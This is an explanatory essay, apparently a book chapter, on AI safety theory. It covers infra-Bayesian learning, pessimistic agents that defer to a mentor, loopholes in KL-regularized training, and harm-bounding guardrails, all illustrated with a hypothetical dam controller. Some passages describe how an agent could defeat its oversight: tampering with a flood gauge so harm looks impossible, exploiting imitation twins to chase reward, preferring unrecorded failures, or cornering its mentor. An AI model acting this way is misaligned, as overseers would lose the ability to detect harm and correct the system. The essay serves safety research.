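Some readers found this odd when Appel and Kosoy first presented the theory online in 2020. They might ask why an agent should care what yellow would have paid once it knows the ball isn't yellow. The reply was that the same question applies to Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to earlier ones. Guarantees about learning are stated from the agent's starting point, so an agent meant to satisfy them has to stay consistent with that starting point. This gives designers a good reason to want the rule, though it won't persuade someone who holds the losing bet. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in 1993, and Kosoy considers the link to reinforcement learning the more novel part of the theory.

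### What can such an agent learn?

In Appel and Kosoy's setup, learning takes place over T rounds. In each round, the agent chooses an action a, receives an observation o, and computes a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. A model M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action. An environment is consistent with M if, after every possible history, the true distribution of observations for each action lies in M(a). The distribution may change from round to round, and even react to the agent's past actions, as long as it stays within the set. Several models can be true at once, since a vague model may be true whenever a precise one is.

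Regret measures how far the agent falls short of what it could have had. Let V(M) be the maximin value of M, the most that any action guarantees under it. The regret against M is then

max over environments consistent with M of [T × V(M) − expected total reward].

If this grows more slowly than T for every model in the class, the agent's average reward eventually at least matches the best guarantee that any true model offers, and can exceed it if the environment is favorable. Appel and Kosoy don't compare the agent with the best action in hindsight, because in some robust Markov decision processes regret measured that way must grow exponentially with episode length.

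Part of their method works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor who bets against the market's forecast when it falls outside the set the model allows, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecasts stayed bad, a true model's bettor would keep winning until it held more than all the money. That is impossible, so the forecasts have to improve. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits when the market overestimates the reward. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for some action, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market forecasts 0.9. The forecast fits the model, so without the pessimist the error might never be corrected.

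For robust Markov decision processes with a finite number of states and actions, this leads to a regret of at most about

H√(S³AT),

ignoring constants and logarithms, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. The previous best bound grew with T^(2/3). With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, the average regret per episode is at most about 707/√T. The bound assumes that an episode's expected rewards can add up to no more than 1 under at least one behavior the model allows. It takes about 50 million episodes to bring the average regret down to 0.1. Learning may be much faster in practice, but the bound doesn't promise it.

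The algorithm is also too slow to run at scale, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether an efficient one with regret proportional to √T exists. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a simpler problem. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks an option, called an arm, and nothing carries over from one round to the next. Here, arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, both balls can have any dimension, and the reward is a linear function of both the arm and the outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome for a given arm must satisfy. An adversary picks the outcomes, subject to those equations.

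The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arms and outcomes it considers possible, and enlarges the ellipsoid when the observed averages fall too far outside it. The learner never has to learn about possibilities the adversary doesn't use. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a regret bound of about T^(2/3) for a version that plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds. GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T, which no learner can beat by more than logarithmic factors. The improved version ends a block of rounds as soon as the evidence against its current ellipsoid is strong enough.

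Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as letting the outcomes form a simplex, the shape that describes probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. In most of these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known, but Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding it is easy and learning is still hard. An existing algorithm works if there are only a few arms, as with a controller that chooses among eight release levels each day, with no effects carried over to the next. Whether an efficient method exists for the tabular problem with many steps remains open.

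### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent stores only the corners of its infradistribution, because the lowest value always occurs at one of them. As a check, they gave it a single affine measure, and it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits.

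In the next test, one arm paid off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chose both probabilities anew in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees a payoff probability of at least 0.4. At worst, this choice earns an average of 0.3 less per pull than the first arm would, whereas always pulling the first arm can earn 0.5 less than the second. The Bayesian agents used for comparison were weak baselines because their priors were concentrated on a single corner of the possible range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would have led to the same choice.

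They also tested Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and an open box always holds $1. Taking only the closed box pays more on average than taking both if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly above and below that threshold. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

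The most informative test used two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, but the agent didn't know which was which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm sometimes lost the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigned none and planned for the worse of the two kinds of world.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
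|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. The Bayesian with the wrong prior did little better when it explored by Thompson sampling, which means acting on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its current probability. Its median regret was then 595.2. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian in the table. This corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm, so the agent almost never used the better one.

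This comparison is better evidence about a wrong prior than about a wrong model. Every agent had the risky world among its hypotheses, and the Bayesian failed because it gave that world a probability of only 1%. The published regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. A Bayesian would then avoid the higher-reward arm if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%. The experiment doesn't test what the infra-Bayesian agent does when no hypothesis contains the trap. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time.

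### At least one hypothesis has to be true

Kosoy and Pathak state that the hypothesis class must still contain a true hypothesis, although a partial one is enough. Including a true one is easy, since "anything can happen" holds in every world. But at the dam, that hypothesis guarantees only −26 whatever the controller does, so a promise to match that guarantee is worthless.

The records hypothesis guarantees 5.9, but it may be false. It requires a release of 50 units to have the same range of outcomes after any history, even after years of such releases. If those releases are washing away the riverbank, the hypothesis fails on the day the bank gives way, and 5.9 is no longer guaranteed.

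A weaker hypothesis might still be true, such as one that says releases of 50 behave as in the records only for runs as long as those in the records, and that anything may happen after that. This hypothesis needs a counter for the length of a run but no variable for the riverbank, and it would make a maximin controller stop before a run became longer than any in the records. Partial hypotheses can therefore protect against some effects that nobody has modeled. But the engineers still have to suspect that duration matters, and the hypothesis is false if the damage adds up across separate runs. They can't leave open everything they haven't checked, because every day is new in some respect and the guarantee would fall back to −26. The reward also depends only on the action and the observation, so damage that doesn't appear in any observation never counts against a plan.

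In 2020, one reader raised the general version of this problem, arguing that if the true world may lie outside the agent's hypotheses, the worst case may too, so the theory simplifies the problem of non-realizability without removing it. Kosoy and Appel answered that the agent has a prior over many partial hypotheses and assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. The agent needs the world to have some simple regularities, which is a much weaker requirement than needing the whole world to be simple. That answer is fair, and the 2025 paper accordingly claims only that the realizability assumption becomes weaker and more realistic. For the riverbank, though, the approach helps only if one of the simple regularities in the class is both true and useful.

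Others worried that catastrophic hypotheses would dominate a worst-case planner's choices. If a meteor might strike at any moment, the planner could give up on everything else. Appel and Kosoy replied that a hypothesis under which every action is equally bad does not affect the choice. If the controller gives "anything can happen" a weight of 5%, that hypothesis subtracts 1.3 from the value of every release and leaves the ranking of the releases unchanged.

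The reply works less well for disasters that depend on the action. Suppose a release of 30 units is certain to be worth 5, and some hypothesis says that any release above 40 may flood the town. Plan A is then worth 5.9 under the records hypothesis and −26 under the flood hypothesis. The controller switches to 30 units once the flood hypothesis's weight exceeds about 2.8%. If the engineers treat both hypotheses as admissible without weighting them, it switches however implausible the flood is. Appel and Kosoy accept the objection in the unweighted case. Their defense in the weighted case relies on a sensible prior, a kind of judgment that sets of probabilities were supposed to make less important.

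Low regret also permits some behavior that a cautious designer would want to rule out. One critic gave the example of an agent that has learned a hot stove burns its hand. If unrelated good events raise its total reward above the guarantee, the regret bound no longer stops it from touching the stove. Similarly, if good weather makes plan A worth 8 a day when the guarantee is 5.9, the controller could waste 2.1 a day without regret. Kosoy replied that an agent using a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis favored it, and that some exploration of this kind may be unavoidable with a rich enough prior.

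That exploration is a serious problem for plan B. Suppose the class also contains a hypothesis that guarantees 10 for a release of 90 units. If that hypothesis is true and the controller never releases 90, it earns about 6 a day and its regret grows by about 4 a day. To keep its regret growing more slowly than T, the controller has to try 90 at some point. It also has to try 90 in the world where that release floods the town, because the two worlds look the same until it does. The simpler of Kosoy and Pathak's algorithms even gives such trials priority. It plays any arm whose possible outcomes are completely unknown before it settles on the arm with the best guarantee.

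This is acceptable when every mistake causes only limited loss and the next round starts fresh. According to the review with the Morse-code example, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of traps (actions with irreversible consequences), and infra-Bayesianism is not intended to provide one.

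## Can a cautious agent be proved not to cause anything unprecedented?

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent that can hand over decisions to a mentor, either a human or a trusted policy, and leaves risky exploration to it, such as a first release of 90 units. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if nobody has told it which events are bad.

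A simpler rule would be to take only actions the mentor has already taken in the same state. But in a complex environment the same state hardly ever comes up twice, and an action that was safe once may not be safe later.

### The worst case among the most probable worlds

The agent starts with a countable set of world models, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. A world model may depend on the whole history, so it can describe a riverbank that weakens over the years. At each step, the agent keeps the most probable models until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy that achieves

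max over policies π of min over kept models ν of V(π, ν),

where V is the expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is maximin again, but the agent's own beliefs determine the set.

In the dam example, changing β can change how much water the agent releases. Suppose the ensemble members that predict 14, 14, 12, 8 and 2 for plan B have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. With β = 0.9, the agent keeps the first four, so B's worst case is 8 and the agent releases 90 units. With β = 0.96, it keeps all five, so B's worst case falls to 2 and the agent releases 50 units.

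Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it needs the mentor. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks for help if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor would get 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 0.15. It also asks whenever every option has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards are always above zero, so a value of zero is lower than any real outcome.

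### A twin for every event

An event E is a set of histories, each of which ends with the action the agent is about to take. "The first release above 60 units" is one example, and "the action that makes a flood inevitable" may be another. Let μ be the true world and w(μ) its prior probability. The theorem says that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)),

E never happens for the first time through an action the agent chose itself. The constant c_E comes from the proof, which uses an imaginary world.

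For any event E, there is a world μ_E that matches the true one until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. If the agent's set contains a program for the true world and allows programs slightly longer and slower than that one, the set also contains a program for μ_E. This program runs the true world's program and checks at every step whether E has happened. The constant c_E is the prior probability of μ_E divided by that of the true world.

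Until E happens, the two world models predict the same observations. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays at c_E however much data the agent collects. The models that the agent leaves out have a combined probability of less than 1 − β, so the agent keeps the twin as long as the twin's probability is above 1 − β.

While the agent keeps the twin, any action that would trigger E has a worst case of zero. The agent takes another action if one has a better worst case and otherwise asks the mentor, so it does not cause E.

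The argument can fail only if the twin's probability drops too low, which requires the probability of the true world, μ, to drop too. Misleading data can cause this, but rarely. In the true world, the inverse of μ's probability never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Otherwise, as Cohen and Hutter explain, someone could profit from a fair bet by waiting for the inverse to rise k-fold. Setting k = c_E w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the theorem.

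Suppose the true world starts with a probability of 0.1 and the check for E adds 20 bits to its program. If each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, c_E is 2^−20, or about one in a million. For a failure probability of 1%, 1 − β must be about 10^−9. The agent could then discard the twin only if the true world's probability fell a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001. The same 1% covers all events with a c_E at least this large together, because any of these guarantees can fail only if the true world's probability drops that far.

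Even at this level of pessimism, ordinary false hypotheses are soon ruled out. If a rival starts out as probable as the true world, about 30 observations, each twice as likely under the true world, are enough to remove it. The harder problem is that 20 bits is less than three characters of text. A 100-character check, or 800 bits, would require 1 − β to be about 10^−244. A designer can choose a prior that favors particular twins, but only for events someone has thought of.

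### Caution without a measurement

This agent is cautious because its hypothesis class is rich, not because it measures how scarce the data are. This matters most for plan A, where the ensemble's small spread gives no warning about the riverbank. An agent with a rich enough class also considers worlds in which everything goes well until the total volume released passes some level, after which all reward stops. It would hand over to the dam's operator before passing that level, even though none of its models has a variable for the bank.

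But the agent has no evidence about the bank. It is just as wary of other events that are equally simple to describe, such as the first release on a 29 February. The agent can rule out a twin only when the twin's event happens and rewards continue. If the operator releases 70 units one day and nothing goes wrong, that refutes every twin that predicted all reward would end after a first release above 60.

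This approach would not work if the engineers gave the agent only the five members of the ensemble, because that set contains no twins. Raising β toward 1 would then give the agent no protection against a weak bank. Cohen and Hutter note that the theorem holds for any class that contains each world's twin for every event in question. Engineers could therefore add twins to a small class by hand, but they would again have to list the events.

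### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the agent's class of world models includes the true world. Cohen and Hutter make this assumption nearly harmless by allowing the class to include every world that a computer could simulate, including worlds with chance events, but then nobody can compute the agent's beliefs. They describe a procedure that approximates the agent's policy, but it is tractable only for very simple classes.

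A program must also be able to tell from the history whether E has happened, under the same time and memory limits as the world models. "The total volume released passes a million units" meets this condition. "The bank loses its strength" meets it only if the recorded actions and observations determine when that happens, though the agent need not see the damage when it occurs.

The theorem allows E to happen if the mentor chooses the action, so it prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor would avoid it. An operator who knows nothing about the bank will probably go on releasing 50 units, as operators have always done in the records. Each time the total passes a new level and nothing happens, the agent learns that this level was safe, and this continues until the bank gives way.

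The agent can also leave the mentor with no good option. If it keeps releases low until only a release of 90 units can prevent an overflow, then hands over to the operator, the operator has to release 90. The theorem still holds, because the agent did not release 90 itself. Ruling this out would require applying the theorem to an earlier event, the last action after which a safe choice was still available.

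### How the agent can outperform its mentor

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and the probability of asking for help goes to zero. These results hold because each of the most probable world models eventually either agrees with the true world about what the agent will observe or stops being among the most probable, so the worst case among them comes close to the truth. Both are limits, with no bound on how long the agent takes to approach them. Cohen and Hutter note that the usual regret bounds are impossible in general environments, because an agent may fall into a trap before it has learned anything.

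A small example shows that the agent can do better than the mentor. The mentor chooses between "heads" and "tails" by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. Another of their results is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action the mentor would never take. The two results are compatible because the agent improves on the mentor by choosing the better of the mentor's own actions more often.

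For complex environments, they offer only an informal argument. A 99% pessimistic agent should act on any regularity that the data support with at least 99% confidence, and people often miss such regularities. This argument is plausible for β = 0.99, but the calculation above required a β of about 0.999999999. Cohen wrote in a post about the paper that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at the required level of pessimism.

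### When the same twins become a loophole

The twins are protective only because the agent plans for the worst case. An agent that averages over its hypotheses can exploit the twins. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a method commonly used on language models, in which developers train the model to earn reward but limit how far it may depart from a base model that imitates people. They measure the departure by the KL divergence, which is large when the trained model often does things to which the base model assigns very low probability.

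Suppose the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. For each hypothesis about how people behave, it also has a twin hypothesis in which they behave the same way until some unprecedented event E and then start pursuing reward as effectively as possible. No past data can rule out the twin. If the twins' programs are Δ bits longer, they have at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's belief. After E, the trained model can therefore pursue reward almost without restraint while diverging from the base model by at most Δ bits in total, however long it continues and however carefully the real people behaved. More training data help very little, since simple unprecedented events become rarer only extremely slowly, as Cohen and colleagues prove.

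They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The trained model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Given a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits) of divergence from the original model per conversation, the teacher used much of it early on, and then both teacher and student stayed silent. When another language model compared the transcripts, it preferred the original model's in 89% of cases.

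The experiment confirms only part of the theory. As the proof predicts, silence was a simple behavior that the trained model could switch to with little penalty, but no unprecedented event triggered the switch and the result was not catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator, rather than the average, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a policy that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the real demonstrator. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

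### Bounding the probability of harm

The pessimistic agent avoids everything unprecedented because it has no definition of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that harm is defined, and represents it with a variable H that equals 1 if harm occurs. Each theory about the world assigns a probability to H = 1 for any situation and proposed action. A safety filter, called a guardrail, rejects an action if a bound on its true probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

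Averaging the theories' estimates may understate the risk if the correct theory is in the minority, while using the highest estimate lets one absurd theory block every action. The paper's bounds therefore depend on how plausible each theory is and how much harm it predicts.

Suppose the dam's engineers have three theories about a release of 90 units and reject any action with a flood probability above 0.10.

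| Theory | Current probability | Flood probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide channel | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Narrow channel | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| Weak bank | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

Averaging over the theories gives a flood probability of 0.051, so a guardrail that used the average would approve plan B.

If observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can use the theory with the largest product. Here that is the narrow channel, which gives a bound of 0.30, so the guardrail rejects plan B. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the true probability of harm never exceeds this bound, because the true theory eventually dominates all others. They don't say how many observations are needed, and if the bank is in fact weak, the true probability is 0.90 and the bound of 0.30 is still too low. The proof also requires any two theories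 to predict different data. At the dam, theories that differ only above 60 units all predict the same records, so more such records would never correct the bound.

The controller's observations aren't independent draws, since its own actions influence them. For this case, the guardrail keeps every theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it kept. The bound is 0.30 with α = 0.05, which excludes the theory that the bank is weak, but rises to 0.90 with α = 0.01, which includes it.

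If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if that prior is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, α has to be below 0.0002. The proof uses the same fact about fair bets as the theorem on precedent. A simpler version of the bound skips the selection and divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior. In this example it gives 120, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

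Twin theories can also differ in how they define harm. In one, H means that the town floods, and in the other, H means that the town's gauge records a flood. No data distinguish the two while the gauge works. An agent that disabled the gauge could make harm look impossible under the second theory. But if α is small enough, the guardrail probably keeps both theories until the gauge first fails. If the first theory also counts tampering with the gauge as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper with it.

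### A bandit that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten features, each present or absent. An unknown subset of the features determined each arm's average reward, so there were 1,024 theories, one for each possible subset. If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so seeking higher rewards conflicted with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

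The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. Raising α to near 1 made it reject few actions, and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A guardrail given the true theory also failed often when it allowed a 10% risk per step, because taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

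The theoretical guarantee doesn't help in choosing a useful α here. Since each theory starts with a probability of 1/1,024, a 99% guarantee requires an α of about 0.00001, and at values that small the guardrail blocks nearly everything. In practice the bound held much more often than guaranteed, but for large α this was misleading, because it held mostly for less dangerous actions. When an action's true harm probability was 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated it.

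The experiment always included the true theory, and it was small enough to calculate every probability exactly. Bengio and colleagues list what a practical version would still need:

- a limit on how overcautious the guardrail can be;
- efficient ways to estimate the probabilities of theories and to find the cautious ones;
- bounds that work with partial explanations instead of complete theories of the world;
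- a way to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into a variable with probabilities;
- a correction for errors in the learned estimates, which an agent might otherwise exploit.

The online note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* asks whether anyone can enforce the bound's conditions without assuming what the bound was supposed to establish. This is a fair worry about the condition that the true theory has positive prior probability. The engineers can't check that condition against the records, because theories with and without a weak bank may fit them equally well.

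### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed building such a guardrail from a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. If the model assigns zero probability to an unprecedented situation, the probability of harm given that situation is undefined. The guardrail could therefore also reject questions whose premise is too improbable, especially where harm could result.

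A formal safety argument followed in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian probabilities of statements in ordinary language, given a fixed dataset. Training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The argument is mainly about a different danger from the dam's, that training might accidentally produce a predictor that hides risks in order to bring about some outcome. The main theorem bounds the probability of getting a dangerous predictor by

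C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply this share.

R could be extremely small if a disaster requires many coordinated errors. In an example with a mental-health chatbot, the predictor would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. If C is limited, the theorem follows by simple algebra, so its usefulness depends on the informal arguments that both numbers are small.

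The 2026 guardrail also differs from the 2024 bounds in using the predictor's overall probability of harm, averaged over hypotheses, instead of the highest estimate among the plausible ones. A twin world with a probability of one in a million would add at most one in a million to the estimated risk, which is negligible if the risk is already 1%. This design avoids the search for a cautious theory, but it removes the mechanism that made the pessimistic agent avoid unprecedented events.

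It also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. The dam is one of these, since a controller that refuses every release lets the reservoir overflow. Many answers that each pass the guardrail could also cause harm together, so someone has to check or assume that the whole sequence stays safe.

Like the earlier results, the argument requires the class of models to contain a correct one. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express any known scientific model. Even so, their guarantee is relative to the Bayesian probabilities, not to the real world. They leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognize a hazard, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. Such harm could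 include a flood from a release of 90 units or the collapse of a riverbank that nobody has measured.

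## Does a model's uncertainty reveal what the model leaves out?

Suppose that long flows of 50 units, like the one in plan A, really are washing away the riverbank, and that the coming collapse makes plan A worth −20 instead of 6. The five ensemble members still predict values between 5.9 and 6.1, because their records contain no measurement of the bank and end before it gives way. So the penalty (with λ = 1), the ban and maximin all still choose plan A.

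A controller that ignored uncertainty would have chosen plan B, which is probably no better, since releasing 90 units would presumably wear down the bank faster. The town needs a smaller release. If a release of 30 units is certain to be worth 5 and doesn't wear down the bank, the penalty makes the controller choose it only when λ exceeds about 16. At that setting, plan B would lose 73 points for its spread, and the controller would reject almost any action that its records didn't cover densely.

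### Two rivers with the same records

Methods other than ensembles have the same problem. Imagine two dams with identical records. The bank below the first dam is rock, and the bank below the second is soft clay that a few more months at 50 units will wash away. An uncertainty score is calculated from the records, the proposed plan and perhaps some random numbers, such as the ensemble members' starting weights. If these inputs are the same at both dams, the score is the same too.

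A more general version allows for chance in the records. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the records in the harmless world and P₁ the distribution in the harmful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the probabilities that a detector raises an alarm in each. If P₀ = P₁, then q₀ = q₁, whatever the detector computes. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful cases must then also raise an alarm in 90% of the harmless ones. If the two distributions differ, the alarm rates can differ too, but

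|q₁ − q₀| ≤ total variation distance between P₀ and P₁.

If the distance is 0.05, a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate catches at most 15% of the harmful cases. Longer records help only if the difference affects what is recorded. If it doesn't, a Bayesian engineer who initially gives soft clay a 2% probability will still give it 2% after a century of measurements.

The argument allows for caution that doesn't come from the records. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is cautious because of the twin worlds in its prior, but it would be just as cautious at the dam above the rock. The argument applies fully only to effects that leave no trace. Eroding clay might cloud the water or change the river's level, and then the right measurements could distinguish the two dams. Whether ordinary uncertainty scores reflect such traces is an empirical question.

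### Hot wax and hidden rice

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied how a robot's safety filter performs when the robot's sensors don't show the dangerous quantity. In their first task, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. They trained one world model on color images and another on both color and thermal images. In 20 trials each, the filter using the model trained with thermal images always lifted the pan, while the filter using the color-only model failed to lift it 85% of the time.

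The camera-only filter intervened, often earlier than the other filter, but its fallback action usually left the pan on the hotplate. When Kim and colleagues compared predictions for a recorded lift, the camera-only model wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat even as the arm raised it. Training on such predictions gives lifting the pan little advantage over leaving it in place. A filter can therefore intervene in the right situation and still choose a useless action, because it lacks the variable that makes one action safer than another.

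The second task involved an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The robot tilted it over a plate, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. A camera can detect a spill but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill with probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

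Kim and colleagues did not test an ensemble's disagreement in either task. Their results show that information was missing and that the filters performed worse as a result, but we can only guess how disagreement would have behaved. Half of the training runs for the rice task used an empty bottle, so the same images and movements sometimes led to a spill and sometimes didn't. Ensemble members trained on such data should agree that the outcome is uncertain, and that kind of uncertainty is usually classified as noise. The riverbank is a harder case because its condition has never made a difference in the dam's records, so it doesn't even show up as noise.

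The paper does offer a direct measure of missing information. Let Y be the label "safe" or "unsafe" and X an observation. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(Y | X) is what remains after the observation. The measure is

1 − H(Y | X)/H(Y),

which is 0 if the observation says nothing about safety and 1 if it settles the question. Kim and colleagues estimated a lower bound for this share by training a simple classifier on the encoded images. For the wax, color images scored 0.221 and thermal images 0.801. Ordinary accuracy hid most of this difference, at 87% against 97%.

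The measure needs labels, though, and for the wax those came from the thermal camera. The dam's engineers would need a record of the bank's condition, and if they had one, they would already know what their model lacked. The measure also covers only the present state. Color images scored 0.962 in the rice task because a spill is easy to see once it has happened. The score did not show that the model couldn't predict a spill.

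Kim and colleagues tried a different remedy for each task. For the wax, they trained a model that received only color images but had to reconstruct the thermal images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The color images still carried little information about safety (the measure was 0.15), and the filter intervened earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the one with a thermal camera. Apparently the model had learned that lifting helps but could not determine how hot the wax was.

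The rice experiment used 50 recorded spills to set a threshold that would let through at most about 12% of spill-causing action sequences. The robot had to stop if the predicted spill probability reached 0.02 with the camera alone, or 0.24 with the touch sensor. Both versions spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the camera-only version allowed 18% of the harmless pours, while the version with the touch sensor allowed 60%. Both remedies depend on someone having measured the hidden quantity or recorded the failure during training.

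In a simulation in the paper's appendix, a small vehicle starts on a hot surface and must leave before it overheats, but the color images show burn marks only after it has left. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the hot surface, where it overheated without any image showing it. A planner that learns to avoid recorded failures may therefore prefer places where failures aren't recorded.

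### Misfit that passes for noise

Some omissions do affect the records, and the model then fits them badly. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that common uncertainty estimates attribute much of this misfit to randomness. They consider a network that outputs a prediction f̂ and an estimated noise variance v. Training minimizes the average of

(y − f̂)²/(2v) + ½ log v,

where y is the observed outcome. For a given f̂, this average is smallest when v equals the mean squared error. If the true mean is f and the true noise variance is σ², the expected value of v is therefore

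(f − f̂)² + σ².

With a bias of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.01, the learned variance is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. The network's estimate of the noise standard deviation is therefore about 0.51, when the real figure is 0.1. If all ensemble members share the bias, their predictions agree, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stays near zero. An engineer who trusted these figures would conclude that the process is random and that a better model wouldn't help.

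Jiménez and colleagues find that the misfit seen with *JUCAL*'s straight lines also affects flexible networks. Training usually includes some regularization, which keeps a network from fitting chance fluctuations in the data but can also smooth away real structure. In their demonstration, the true curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. An ensemble failed to fit the oscillations. Its predictions were most wrong there, yet it overestimated the noise and its members disagreed very little.

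When the training set grew from 100 points to 500, the ensemble became more confident but remained biased. Its average bias fell from 0.147 to 0.100, while its estimated epistemic variance fell from 0.007 to 0.004. These variances correspond to typical spreads of about 0.08 and 0.06, both smaller than the bias at the same training size.

Ensembles can also understate the effect of scarce data. When the members start from different random weights but learn from the same dataset, their disagreement shows how much the prediction depends on those weights, not how much it would change with a different dataset. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. With 100 points per dataset, the variance across all these networks was 0.041, about six times the variance within an ordinary ensemble.

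The result affects which penalty to choose. MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any member predicts, which grows when a member fits its own bias as noise. UNISafe's measure subtracts the part of the uncertainty that the members model as noise, so it would lose that signal, and probably the signal from the rice bottle too.

Jiménez and colleagues advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. This is good advice for a model that fits its records badly, but at the dam, held-out releases of 50 units would confirm the model's predictions until the bank failed.

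### Can calibration rescue the estimates?

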